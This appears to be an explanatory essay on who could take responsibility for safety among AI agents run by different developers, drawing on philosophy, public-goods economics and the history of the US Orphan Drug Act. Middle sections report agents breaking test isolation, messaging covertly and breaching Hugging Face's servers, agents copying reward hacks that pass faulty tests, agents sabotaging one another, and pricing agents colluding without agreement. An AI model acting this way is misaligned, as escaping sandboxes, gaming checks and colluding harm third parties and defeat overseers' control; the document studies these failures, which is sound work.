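# Who could take responsibility for safe interaction among AI systems that no single developer controls

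## What does it mean for a problem to have an owner?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying, coding or negotiating, with little step-by-step human direction. Different companies build these agents, different people and firms use them, and the agents interact with one another. Each company can test and correct its own product, but responsibility for harm that arises from interactions between agents is harder to assign because no single company controls all of its causes. Rare diseases, drug-resistant infections and debris in orbit posed a similar problem earlier, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from moral philosophy and the economics of shared benefits.

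Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a washing machine for no more than $450, with delivery by Friday. A retailer lists one at $400. Holding a delivery slot is free, so the shopper's agent holds five while it compares options. The retailer's pricing agent treats the five holds as five interested buyers and raises the price to $460. The delivery firm's agent treats the holds as five deliveries and hires an extra van for $80. The price now exceeds the shopper's limit, so the shopper's agent cancels the slots and ends the search. Although all three agents followed their instructions, the shopper has no washing machine, the retailer has lost a sale it would have made at $400, and the delivery firm has paid for an empty van.

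A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, so the shopper, the retailer and the delivery firm are all principals. The developer builds the AI model or agent, and the deployer puts it to use. One company may do both, but often several are involved. The shopper may use an app whose operator rents a model from an AI company, and the retailer may have bought its pricing agent from a software firm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a finer division in the European Union's AI Act, which separates the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the finished system and the deployer. The paper argues that agents widen the existing gaps in what each of these parties knows. A many-principal system is one in which agents acting for different principals affect one another.

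Gardhouse and colleagues describe a failure by one agent, in which the AI company Anthropic set its model Claude to run an office vending machine. The machine lost money within a month, in part because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in its own offices improved substantially, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. The repair was clearly Anthropic's job, because it had the records, the staff and the power to change the system. In the washing-machine case, nobody has all three.

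### The five parts of ownership

An institution fully owns a problem when it has a mandate to deal with it, has the money, information and authority to do so, and must answer for the result.

| Part | What it consists of | In the washing-machine case |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A recognised charge to deal with the problem | Nobody has the job of looking after dealings between the three agents |
| Money | Funds for the work, for as long as the work lasts | Each firm pays for its own agent only |
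| Information | A view of what happens across all the parties | Each firm holds its own records |
| Authority | Power to make others change what they do | The delivery firm can rewrite its booking rules but not the retailer's pricing |
| Answerability | A duty to explain the result to someone who can judge it | Each firm answers to its own customers for its own agent |

Alexander Shakow, formerly of the World Bank, applied a similar checklist to five international bodies in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). It covered mandate, governance, monitoring, budget, management's freedom to hire and fire, and independent evaluation. His assessments show that a clear mandate does not guarantee the means to act on it. The World Health Organization had a satisfactory mandate but a weak budget that relied too heavily on donors. The World Trade Organization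 had a strong mandate on trade, but its director-general could not open a dispute case even over a blatant violation, and it had no independent evaluator. Of the five, only the International Monetary Fund escaped severe budget trouble. These are one consultant's judgements from two decades ago, and Shakow did not present them as the product of a formula.

Shakow's term "lead institution" is useful for a body that is weaker than an owner but that others recognise as coordinating work on a problem, whether or not it has legal power. In his account, a lead institution may leave monitoring or standard-setting to others, provided it makes sure somebody does the work.

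Answerability is perhaps the easiest part of ownership to leave vague. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. The forum might be a government department, an oversight committee or, in some circumstances, a journalist. Anyone who calls a company accountable for its agents therefore also has to specify who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For losses arising from interactions between agents, it is already unclear who answers and for what.

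### The problem of many hands

Without an owner appointed in advance, it is often difficult to determine who is responsible for a loss after it happens. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson explained that many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands, a term that now covers any outcome to which many people contributed but which none of them controlled.

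*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejects the common excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone involved, and no one would be responsible. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse when an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. An app operator might be excused for not foreseeing a price rise the first time free holds set one off, but hardly the tenth time.

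Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm from a disaster can exceed the total blame that individuals deserve for it. The washing-machine case is an extreme example, because it involves hardly any individual fault.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in a 1996 essay on accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* sets out the four levels at which she saw it operate. First, companies produce software with no one person in charge of every decision. Second, separate groups within a company write separate modules and add code from outside. Third, the finished system depends on other software systems, which may be unreliable or work badly together. Fourth, the fault may lie in the hardware or in how the hardware and code interact. Losses between agents belong mostly to the third level, but the other systems now belong to parties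 with their own interests. Machine learning has also involved more people at the other levels, since developers build on pre-trained models made by many people.

Scholars disagree about how far this prevents blame. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to declare a shortfall in individual responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* likewise treats tracing harm through a chain of components as a solvable technical challenge. In the washing-machine case, better records would show exactly how five free holds became an empty van, which might give a court more evidence. But they would not by themselves stop the same thing from happening the following week.

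Responsibility for a past harm differs from responsibility for a continuing task. A fire brigade, for example, has a duty to be ready for the next fire, whoever starts it. Thompson's idea of prospective design responsibility is similar. An organisation appoints particular people as overseers, with precisely defined duties to watch its structure and change it, or recommend changes, before it does harm. If they neglect these duties, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the eventual disaster. The overseers need to be independent and to know a great deal, but Thompson admits that these needs conflict, since inside knowledge tends to come from friendships with insiders.

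Thompson's proposal works only if somebody can create the office. A company's board can do that for the company, and a legislature can do it for government agencies. The shopper, the retailer and the delivery firm have no board in common. The first problem for many-principal systems is therefore deciding who appoints the overseer and who pays.

### Why nobody pays

The shopper's agent held five slots, which cost the shopper nothing and the delivery firm $80. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Parties who know each other may be able to resolve a simple externality without outside help. If the delivery firm charged $2 for a hold, the agent would probably hold one slot instead of five. The firm cannot fix the problem this way when it cannot see where the loss came from, or when hundreds of agents cause the loss together.

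Suppose that ten developers could set up shared monitoring, a service that combines records from all their agents and warns of harmful patterns. If everybody is safer once it exists, including those who did not contribute, it is a public good. Scott Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods sets out the two tests economists use: one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can be shut out. The second test matters for how the service can be funded. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, use the standard name "club good" for something that passes the first test but can be withheld from people who don't pay. Warnings sent only to subscribers would be a club good, and subscriptions could pay for them. A general fall in accidents would not be a club good, because non-subscribers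 would benefit from it too.

If the monitoring costs 50 and brings each of the ten developers a benefit of 10, it is worth 100 in total, but a developer who built it alone would spend 50 to gain 10, so nobody does. Six developers could split the cost at about 8.3 each and come out slightly ahead, while the other four got the full benefit for free. Every developer would rather be one of those four, which is the free-rider problem. The monitoring could still get built, because if one of the six left, the other five would only break even and the plan would probably collapse, so each has some reason to stay. Barrett thinks an all-or-nothing good like this will probably get built, provided that the beneficiaries coordinate their contributions, but someone still has to bring them together.

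If one large firm instead gains 60 from the monitoring, it will pay the full 50, keep a net gain of 10, and let the other nine benefit for free. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group with such a member "privileged". The group gets its public good without any agreement, but it gets the version that suits the large firm. If a better version cost another 20 and brought each of the ten firms another 5, the group would gain 50 from the upgrade. The large firm would gain only 5, so it would not pay the extra 20.

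The eradication of smallpox suggests some caution about relying on a privileged member. By the figures Barrett cites, the campaign needed about $100 million in outside assistance over roughly ten years and afterwards saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone gained $150 million a year, which is more than the total outside assistance. On Olson's reasoning, it had ample reason to pay for all of it. Yet about a third of the assistance came from contributions that the World Health Assembly made compulsory, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions that made up the rest miserly. The campaign came close to failure. A party with enough to gain makes supply possible, but it may still wait to see whether others will pay.

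### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Smallpox also differed from the monitoring example in that no country could eradicate it alone. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, and that other rules matter in practice.

Under the sum rule, every contribution adds to the total, as when all the drivers and households in a town affect how clean its air is. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. If one resident of a block of flats leaves the front door unlocked, the whole building is less secure. Eradicating a disease follows this rule, because one country where it survives can reinfect the rest. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Lost hikers who have one good map gain nothing from four poor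 ones. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which a private American foundation funded and the whole world uses.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several parties. In his model party *i* puts in effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit and receives a value *vᵢ* if the system works. Its expected payoff is

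P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system works and F is the rule for combining efforts: their sum, their minimum or their maximum. Each party adds effort until one more unit would cost more than the improvement is worth to it, so what counts is the ratio of its value to its cost. Under the sum and best-shot rules the party with the highest ratio does all the work and the other rides free. Under the weakest-link rule the party with the lowest ratio decides how reliable the system is, since nobody gains by doing more than that party does.

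Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in supply is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. A resident who leaves the front door open is exposed along with everybody else, so the weakest-link rule gives people little to gain from slacking. Under the best-shot rule, one person's contribution can be enough for everyone, so a hiker who expects someone else to bring a map has little reason to bring one too. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions in turn-taking experiments, and the results strongly confirmed this order.

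That result is reassuring only if the parties are alike. Varian shows that a weakest-link group of identical parties can reach the level that is best for all of them, whatever the group's size, but can also get stuck at a lower level if everyone expects little of the others. When the parties' costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows, because each newcomer may be the new weakest link. AI developers range from some of the world's largest companies to people working alone, so the second result fits them better. Persuading the leading firms to do more would therefore achieve little for any weakest-link task. Someone has to bring the weakest developers up to a higher level, either by funding them or by setting a minimum standard.

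A single problem can contain tasks of all three types. Weldon and colleagues count at least nine distinct collective action problems within antimicrobial resistance. In shared monitoring, incident reporting looks like a sum, since each report adds information. Checking which principal an agent acts for looks like a weakest link, because one careless identity issuer can let impostors in everywhere. Inventing a good detection method needs only one success.

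### Push and pull incentives

When nobody gains enough from solving a problem to act, a funder can add an incentive. A push incentive, such as a grant or a tax credit, lowers the cost of trying, and the funder pays it whether or not the work succeeds. A pull incentive, such as a prize, a purchase commitment or a period of exclusive sales, rewards only a successful result.

Suppose a developer would gain 10 from monitoring that costs 50 to attempt and has an 80% chance of success. Its expected gain is 8, so a grant of slightly more than 42 is enough to make it try. A prize has to be larger, a little over 52.5, because the developer collects it only if the attempt succeeds. The funder pays about 42 on average in both cases. If the attempt fails, the funder bears the loss under a grant and the developer bears it under a prize. A large company can absorb that loss more easily than a small one.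 The prize also requires the funder to define success before anyone has built the monitoring.

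## What can go wrong between AI systems that no single developer can fix?

AI developers mostly test their agents one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticised this practice in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* because the same agents will soon deal with one another. All three agents in the washing-machine case could have passed individual tests, because the loss appeared only when they ran together.

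### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Copies of the same model tend to do the same thing at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents running its Claude models shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents repeated their requests about 30 times a second to get their own jobs in. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. One agent behaving like this would probably have done little harm.

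Groups of agents can also fail to combine what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that the evidence they all shared favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models only 17% to 36%.

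Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A developer can show that an agent accepts correction, or that people can monitor it, without showing that the same is true of a group of such agents. The group may also have dangerous abilities that none of its members has.

Anthropic built and ran every agent in its experiments, so it could retrain the model, rewrite the instructions or limit requests to the queue. The results therefore show what can happen when agents interact, but not a problem that no single developer could fix.

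### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

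Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In their set-up, a driver makes way for an ambulance by moving right under the American rules and left under the Indian ones. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but greater ability alone would not let a driver predict which side a stranger will choose. The researchers could have taught both models the same rule because they controlled both, whereas two carmakers would have to agree on one. That should be fairly easy, since no driver gains by breaking such a rule once everyone else follows it.

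Conflict in this broad sense does not require hostility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The washing-machine case also counts as conflict, because a sale at $400 with one delivery slot would have been better for all three parties. There is also evidence from a 2024 experiment on 15 language models, in which agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

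Agents sometimes become hostile to one another. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began shutting down one another's programs and accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Anthropic could have ended the dispute at any time by choosing one language, but if the agents had worked for three rival firms, nobody could have made that choice for all three.

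Some of the evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began in 2017 to use software that sets prices using data such as past prices and information about competitors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites research which found that the software raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted the software. No single developer or station controlled that outcome, and the drivers who paid the higher prices had no say in it. Competition authorities have a mandate to deal with price-fixing, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that existing law may not cover software that raises prices without any agreement between firms.

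Whoever is responsible for preventing miscoordination among AI systems mostly needs to bring the parties together to agree on a standard, but preventing conflict or collusion also requires the authority to make parties give up what they gain from it. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared standards can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion arise because agents gain from them. Hammond and colleagues likewise expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

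### Three tiers of governance

In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework it prepared for the Australian government's AI Safety Institute. The framework distinguishes three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example |
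|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | A retailer's stock agent and pricing agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | The agreement binds all of them | A marketplace with terms for the agents of shoppers, shops and delivery firms |
| Open environments | Nobody has central authority | Each party must verify claims for itself, if it can | A shopper's agent dealing with unknown agents across the web |

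A marketplace could have prevented the washing-machine loss by showing the retailer that all five holds came from one shopper. In an open environment, each firm can only protect itself, for example by distrusting every unknown agent, capping its own agent's spending or refusing to deal.

Reid and colleagues say that organisations choose whether to enter a tier, so a cautious company might stay out of open environments. Their consultations with businesses in mid-2026 suggest that most companies were doing so. Companies used agents internally or gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks, and they rarely designed systems in which several agents work together. The risks of the open tier are therefore still largely a forecast. But consumers had begun to send their own agents, such as OpenClaw, to companies' websites and needed nobody's approval to do so, which means a company may be dealing with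 unknown agents without having chosen to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test, and OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave each other messages and get online. They then shared discoveries, divided up the work and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service.

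Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The messages also changed what individual agents did. One agent paused because it judged that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

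It is hard to tell from this how strongly the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The agents that read them may have been the easiest to persuade.

OpenAI built and ran all of these agents, so it was already responsible for the problem. It had the records and the power to stop the test, but it did not act on early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided to let the test continue. When other staff dealt with a related outage in early July, their leaders did not know about the messages.

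OpenAI began stopping the test runs after another alert on July 19. It has since isolated its tests more strictly, required monitoring and clarified who can stop a test. It published its findings in August, and two independent research firms published reports on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

Agents that Hugging Face did not control harmed the company, so the incident was an externality as well as an internal failure. Still, OpenAI could stop every agent involved. If agents from five companies had been exchanging messages, OpenAI could have stopped only its own.

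### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the influence of other agents in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. He fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions told them to report any task they could not complete and forbade them to write code just to get past a test. An agent cheated if it wrote such code and made the faulty test pass.

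Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Imitation was not the only cause, since 33% of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams after he removed it from their instructions.

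Catching a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the reviewed cheats cheated too. They could still see working code in the file. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did when it had already been accepted.

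Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent per network cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later where honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end where they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

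The evidence on whether the habit of cheating lasts is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation than agents that had not (70% compared with 32%). The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on a second problem.

The 94% may not apply generally, because about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The one Anthropic model he tested, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. However, he cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies more may depend on the setting.

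One researcher controlled all the agents and the shared file, so these experiments do not show an ownership gap either. Vaid mainly proposes accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and whoever runs the shared file can do that. Responsibility is more divided in a public software project where many companies' agents contribute. The maintainers decide which code to accept, while each developer controls only its own agents. A developer who knows that its agent cheats 7% of the time when working alone cannot predict from that how it will behave in someone else's project.

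### Higher prices without an agreement

Shops that compete on price normally undercut one another until none can gain by changing its price alone. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language-model agents do the same. They put two pricing agents in a simulated market and told each, in plain language, to maximise its own firm's long-term profit. They did not suggest collusion, give the agents any way to message each other, or tell either agent that its rival was a computer program. Prices quickly settled well above the competitive level, and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2.

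Small changes to the wording of the instructions greatly affected prices. Fish and colleagues also found that reasoning about avoiding price wars was a partial cause of high prices. When they replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage on that subject, the agent set substantially higher prices.

Keppo and colleagues examined what happens when the sellers differ, as they would in most real markets. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead each agent planned, how much it knew about its rivals' past prices and how many agents took part.

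| Sellers in the simulated market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents, both planning far ahead | 22% |
| One planning far ahead, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data about past prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

These results suggest that a varied market with many sellers may solve much of the problem without an owner. But variety does not always help. Pairing a large model with a small one made hardly any difference, and Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Having five sellers does not guarantee competition either. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five simulated firms chose how much to produce, and average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive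 benchmark. The two markets work differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

How a seller sets up its agent may explain some of the disagreement. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two setups. Agents that chose a price every round after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plan only occasionally moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. Prices were also high in some markets that mixed the two setups. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority checking such agents would have to look beyond the model and its instructions.

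Banning private messages would not be enough to stop AI agents from coordinating prices. When Anthropic gave between three and eight Claude agents a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When it removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Researchers ran all the agents in these experiments, so they could change any part of the market. In a real market, the developer controls the model, each seller controls its own agent's setup, and neither controls the rival. A developer could train its model to price competitively, but sellers who profit from high prices could switch to another model. Customers have the most reason to want a change, but they control none of the agents.

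### Moltbook and the missing principals

A regulator investigating high prices would know which sellers to question. It is harder to know whom to question about the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reid and colleagues report that the site had over 1.5 million agents, but that security researchers could find only around 17,000 human principals behind them, an average of about 88 agents for each known principal.

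The figures show that a thousand agents recommending the same product may represent a thousand people or just one. This does not mean that most of the agents were there to deceive anyone, since one person may have good reasons to run many agents. No single developer or principal controlled all the agents on Moltbook. The site's operator could demand proof of identity from everyone who joins, but this would not identify the same agents elsewhere, and no one is responsible for identifying them across sites.

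### Five functions that nobody supplies

Reid and colleagues identify five functions that open environments lack. Technical standards exist for some of them, and several organisations have begun work on parts of the problem. But no shared service has enough trust and coverage for agents everywhere to rely on it.

A trusted identity would let an agent prove which person or organisation it acts for. An agent that lacks one can break a promise and return under another name. The technology for digital credentials is mature, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents the way the non-profit Let's Encrypt does for websites. A company that runs an agent platform can identify the agents on it but has little reason to identify agents elsewhere. People who run agents on their own computers have no issuer at all, and nobody can make them join an identity system. It is also hard to tell everyone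 that a credential is no longer valid. Existing systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which does not suit agents that run for months.

A reputation system would let a shopper's agent check how a retailer's agent had treated earlier customers. Someone could abuse it by registering a hundred identities and having them praise one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Preventing this requires trusted identities to be in place first. According to Reid and colleagues, language models also give too much weight to praise when they summarise reviews. A sound system would therefore have to reward people for reporting bad experiences and let outsiders audit it. One marketplace could do all this for its own members, but a dishonest agent could move to another and start again, so several platforms would have to agree to share and recognise the same records.

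Emergency stops would work like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices move too sharply. Suppose thousands of agents use the same free translation tool and an attacker tampers with it. The tool's operator can withdraw it, but by then some agents may have passed harmful instructions to agents at other companies. To stop the damage, many platforms would have to halt activity together and restore earlier versions of whatever was affected, but their operators have no forum for organising this. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for halting other people's business.

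Monitoring the whole population of agents would mean looking for patterns that don't appear in any single agent's records, such as a small group of agents gaining unusual influence over the rest. A marketplace operator can do this because all dealings there pass through its system. On the open web, nobody sees all the dealings, and each company sees only those of its own agents. Companies could combine their records or estimate population-wide patterns from a sample, but the methods are at an early stage, and no one has settled what kind of institution would run them.

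People could check what agents had agreed and why if the agents communicated in language humans can read. Agents that often deal with each other may drift into a shorthand that is faster for them but meaningless to anyone else, and people might not notice until they needed to investigate something. A company can require its own agents to write a plain account of every deal, but it can't require this of agents it doesn't control. Even its own agents' accounts may not match the actual reasoning behind a deal. Reid and colleagues leave open whether people need to be able to read every message, or whether translation tools and separate plain-language records would be enough.

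## How did rare diseases come to have an owner?

Before 1983, nobody was responsible for supplying treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies expected to lose money on such treatments, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could only approve or reject the drugs that companies chose to submit. A small group of patients and families persuaded Congress to offer companies tax relief and protection from competitors for these drugs, and an office within the FDA decided which drugs qualified.

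### Too few patients to pay for the trials

A company has to test a new drug before it can sell it, and the cost of testing does not shrink in proportion to the number of patients. If trials cost $80 million, the company needs $80 from each patient to recover that cost when there are a million patients, but $16,000 from each when there are 5,000.

The main problem with rare diseases is that too few people need each drug to cover its cost. Those people would mostly pay for the drug themselves, directly or through insurance, unlike in the washing-machine case, where the loss was an externality because the delivery firm paid for something the shopper's agent did. An externality does arise when a company cannot patent a drug, because rivals can then sell it without paying for the trials that proved it works.

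Testing became more expensive after 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Mikami (2017), in *Orphans in the Market*, recounts that companies had previously supplied some "service drugs" at a loss. Under the new rules, the FDA told companies to file a notice for every drug they were already testing or withdraw it, and they withdrew a quarter of those drugs. In 1963, Harry Shirkey of the American Academy of Pediatrics spoke of "pharmaceutical orphans", meaning drugs that the FDA had approved for adults but not for children. "Orphan" later came to cover any drug that companies neglected because it would not be profitable.

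### How patients' families got a law passed

Abbey Meyers of Connecticut had a son with Tourette syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds. The drug pimozide was in trials for it. According to The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25*, the trial stopped when McNeil Laboratories gave up on pimozide because it did not work for schizophrenia, a much more common illness. Another patient tried to bring a supply from Canada, but customs officials blocked it. Meyers and that patient's mother then went to Henry Waxman, a California congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on health, as MDedge reports.

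Meanwhile Melvin Van Woert, a researcher in New York, had found a treatment for myoclonus, a disorder that causes sudden muscle jerks, but had to make one of its ingredients in his own laboratory. He asked the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the drug industry's association for help, but none could offer a solution. He and one of his patients, Sharon Dobkin, persuaded their representative, Elizabeth Holtzman, to introduce a bill, and Waxman's subcommittee held a hearing on it in June 1980.

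Pimozide and Van Woert's treatment already existed, so Holtzman's bill was mainly about getting existing drugs to patients. But Meyers had contacted other patient groups before she testified, and some told her that nobody had ever developed a treatment for their disease. Mikami traces a wider view of the problem to these conversations. Waxman's bill, which replaced Holtzman's, also rewarded companies for inventing new drugs.

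A short newspaper article about the 1980 hearing caught the attention of Maurice Klugman, who had a rare cancer. His brother Jack starred in the television drama *Quincy, M.E.*, and together they produced an episode about a patient with Tourette syndrome. Viewers sent Jack Klugman hundreds of letters, which he passed on to Meyers. The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD) says the letters became the mailing list for the coalition it grew out of. A later episode staged a march on Washington, and Meyers told 99% Invisible's *Orphan Drugs* that there would have been no Act without it.

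The large drug companies opposed the bill, so television was probably not enough to get it passed. They argued that the FDA was too slow to approve drugs of every kind and that rare diseases needed no law of their own. Mikami explains how makers of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines, led them to change their position. The generic makers saw that many orphan drugs had no patent and that offering to make them would be good publicity, so they set up an institute for the purpose. The large companies were fighting the generic makers over patent law and did not want to look worse than their opponents, so they supported the bill. President Ronald Reagan signed it in January 1983.

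### What the FDA took charge of

The FDA had an Office of Orphan Products Development by 1982. Its first director, Marion Finkel, had already led two FDA studies of unprofitable drugs. The first, in 1975, made no real recommendations because the reasons for neglect seemed too varied. The second, which began in 1978, recommended giving companies financial help with trials, which they would repay once their drugs were on sale.

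The Act gave Finkel's office a clear mandate, but at first the office had little money and poor information. Congress had authorised grants for clinical trials, but the Reagan administration did not budget for them in 1983 or 1984. To qualify for the incentives, a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable. The FDA could not check this, because companies did not normally tell it their prices or development costs.

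Finkel suggested counting patients instead and proposed a limit of 100,000. During a break in a meeting, Meyers, who represented patients, told her privately that this would exclude at least Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. In 1984 Congress set the limit at 200,000. The FDA could verify that number far more easily than a profit forecast, although Meyers had helped to choose it with particular diseases in mind.

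The office's authority was also narrow. It could decide which drugs qualified, and the FDA could keep rivals off the market, but neither could limit prices or order a company to develop a drug. In 1985 Congress created a commission to review the work of government agencies and private organisations on rare diseases, and its members included Meyers and Van Woert. The commission reported that the government had spent $1.3 billion on rare-disease research in 1987, more than half of it on about 200 rare cancers, which left about $640 million for some 4,800 other diseases. The FDA had become responsible for drawing companies into the field, but not for the earlier research or the prices patients paid.

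### The incentives

The main pull incentive is exclusivity. For seven years after approving an orphan drug, the FDA may not approve another company's version for the same use. A rival can still sell a different drug for the same disease. Congress at first limited exclusivity to drugs that could not be patented, then extended it to all orphan drugs in 1985.

The main push incentive is a tax credit, which originally covered 50% of the cost of clinical trials. Congress cut it to 25% in the tax reform of 2017. A company can carry unused credit forward, but a young firm with no taxable profits has to wait for the benefit. The FDA also gives grants for trials, advises companies on designing them, and waives the fee companies normally pay when they apply for approval.

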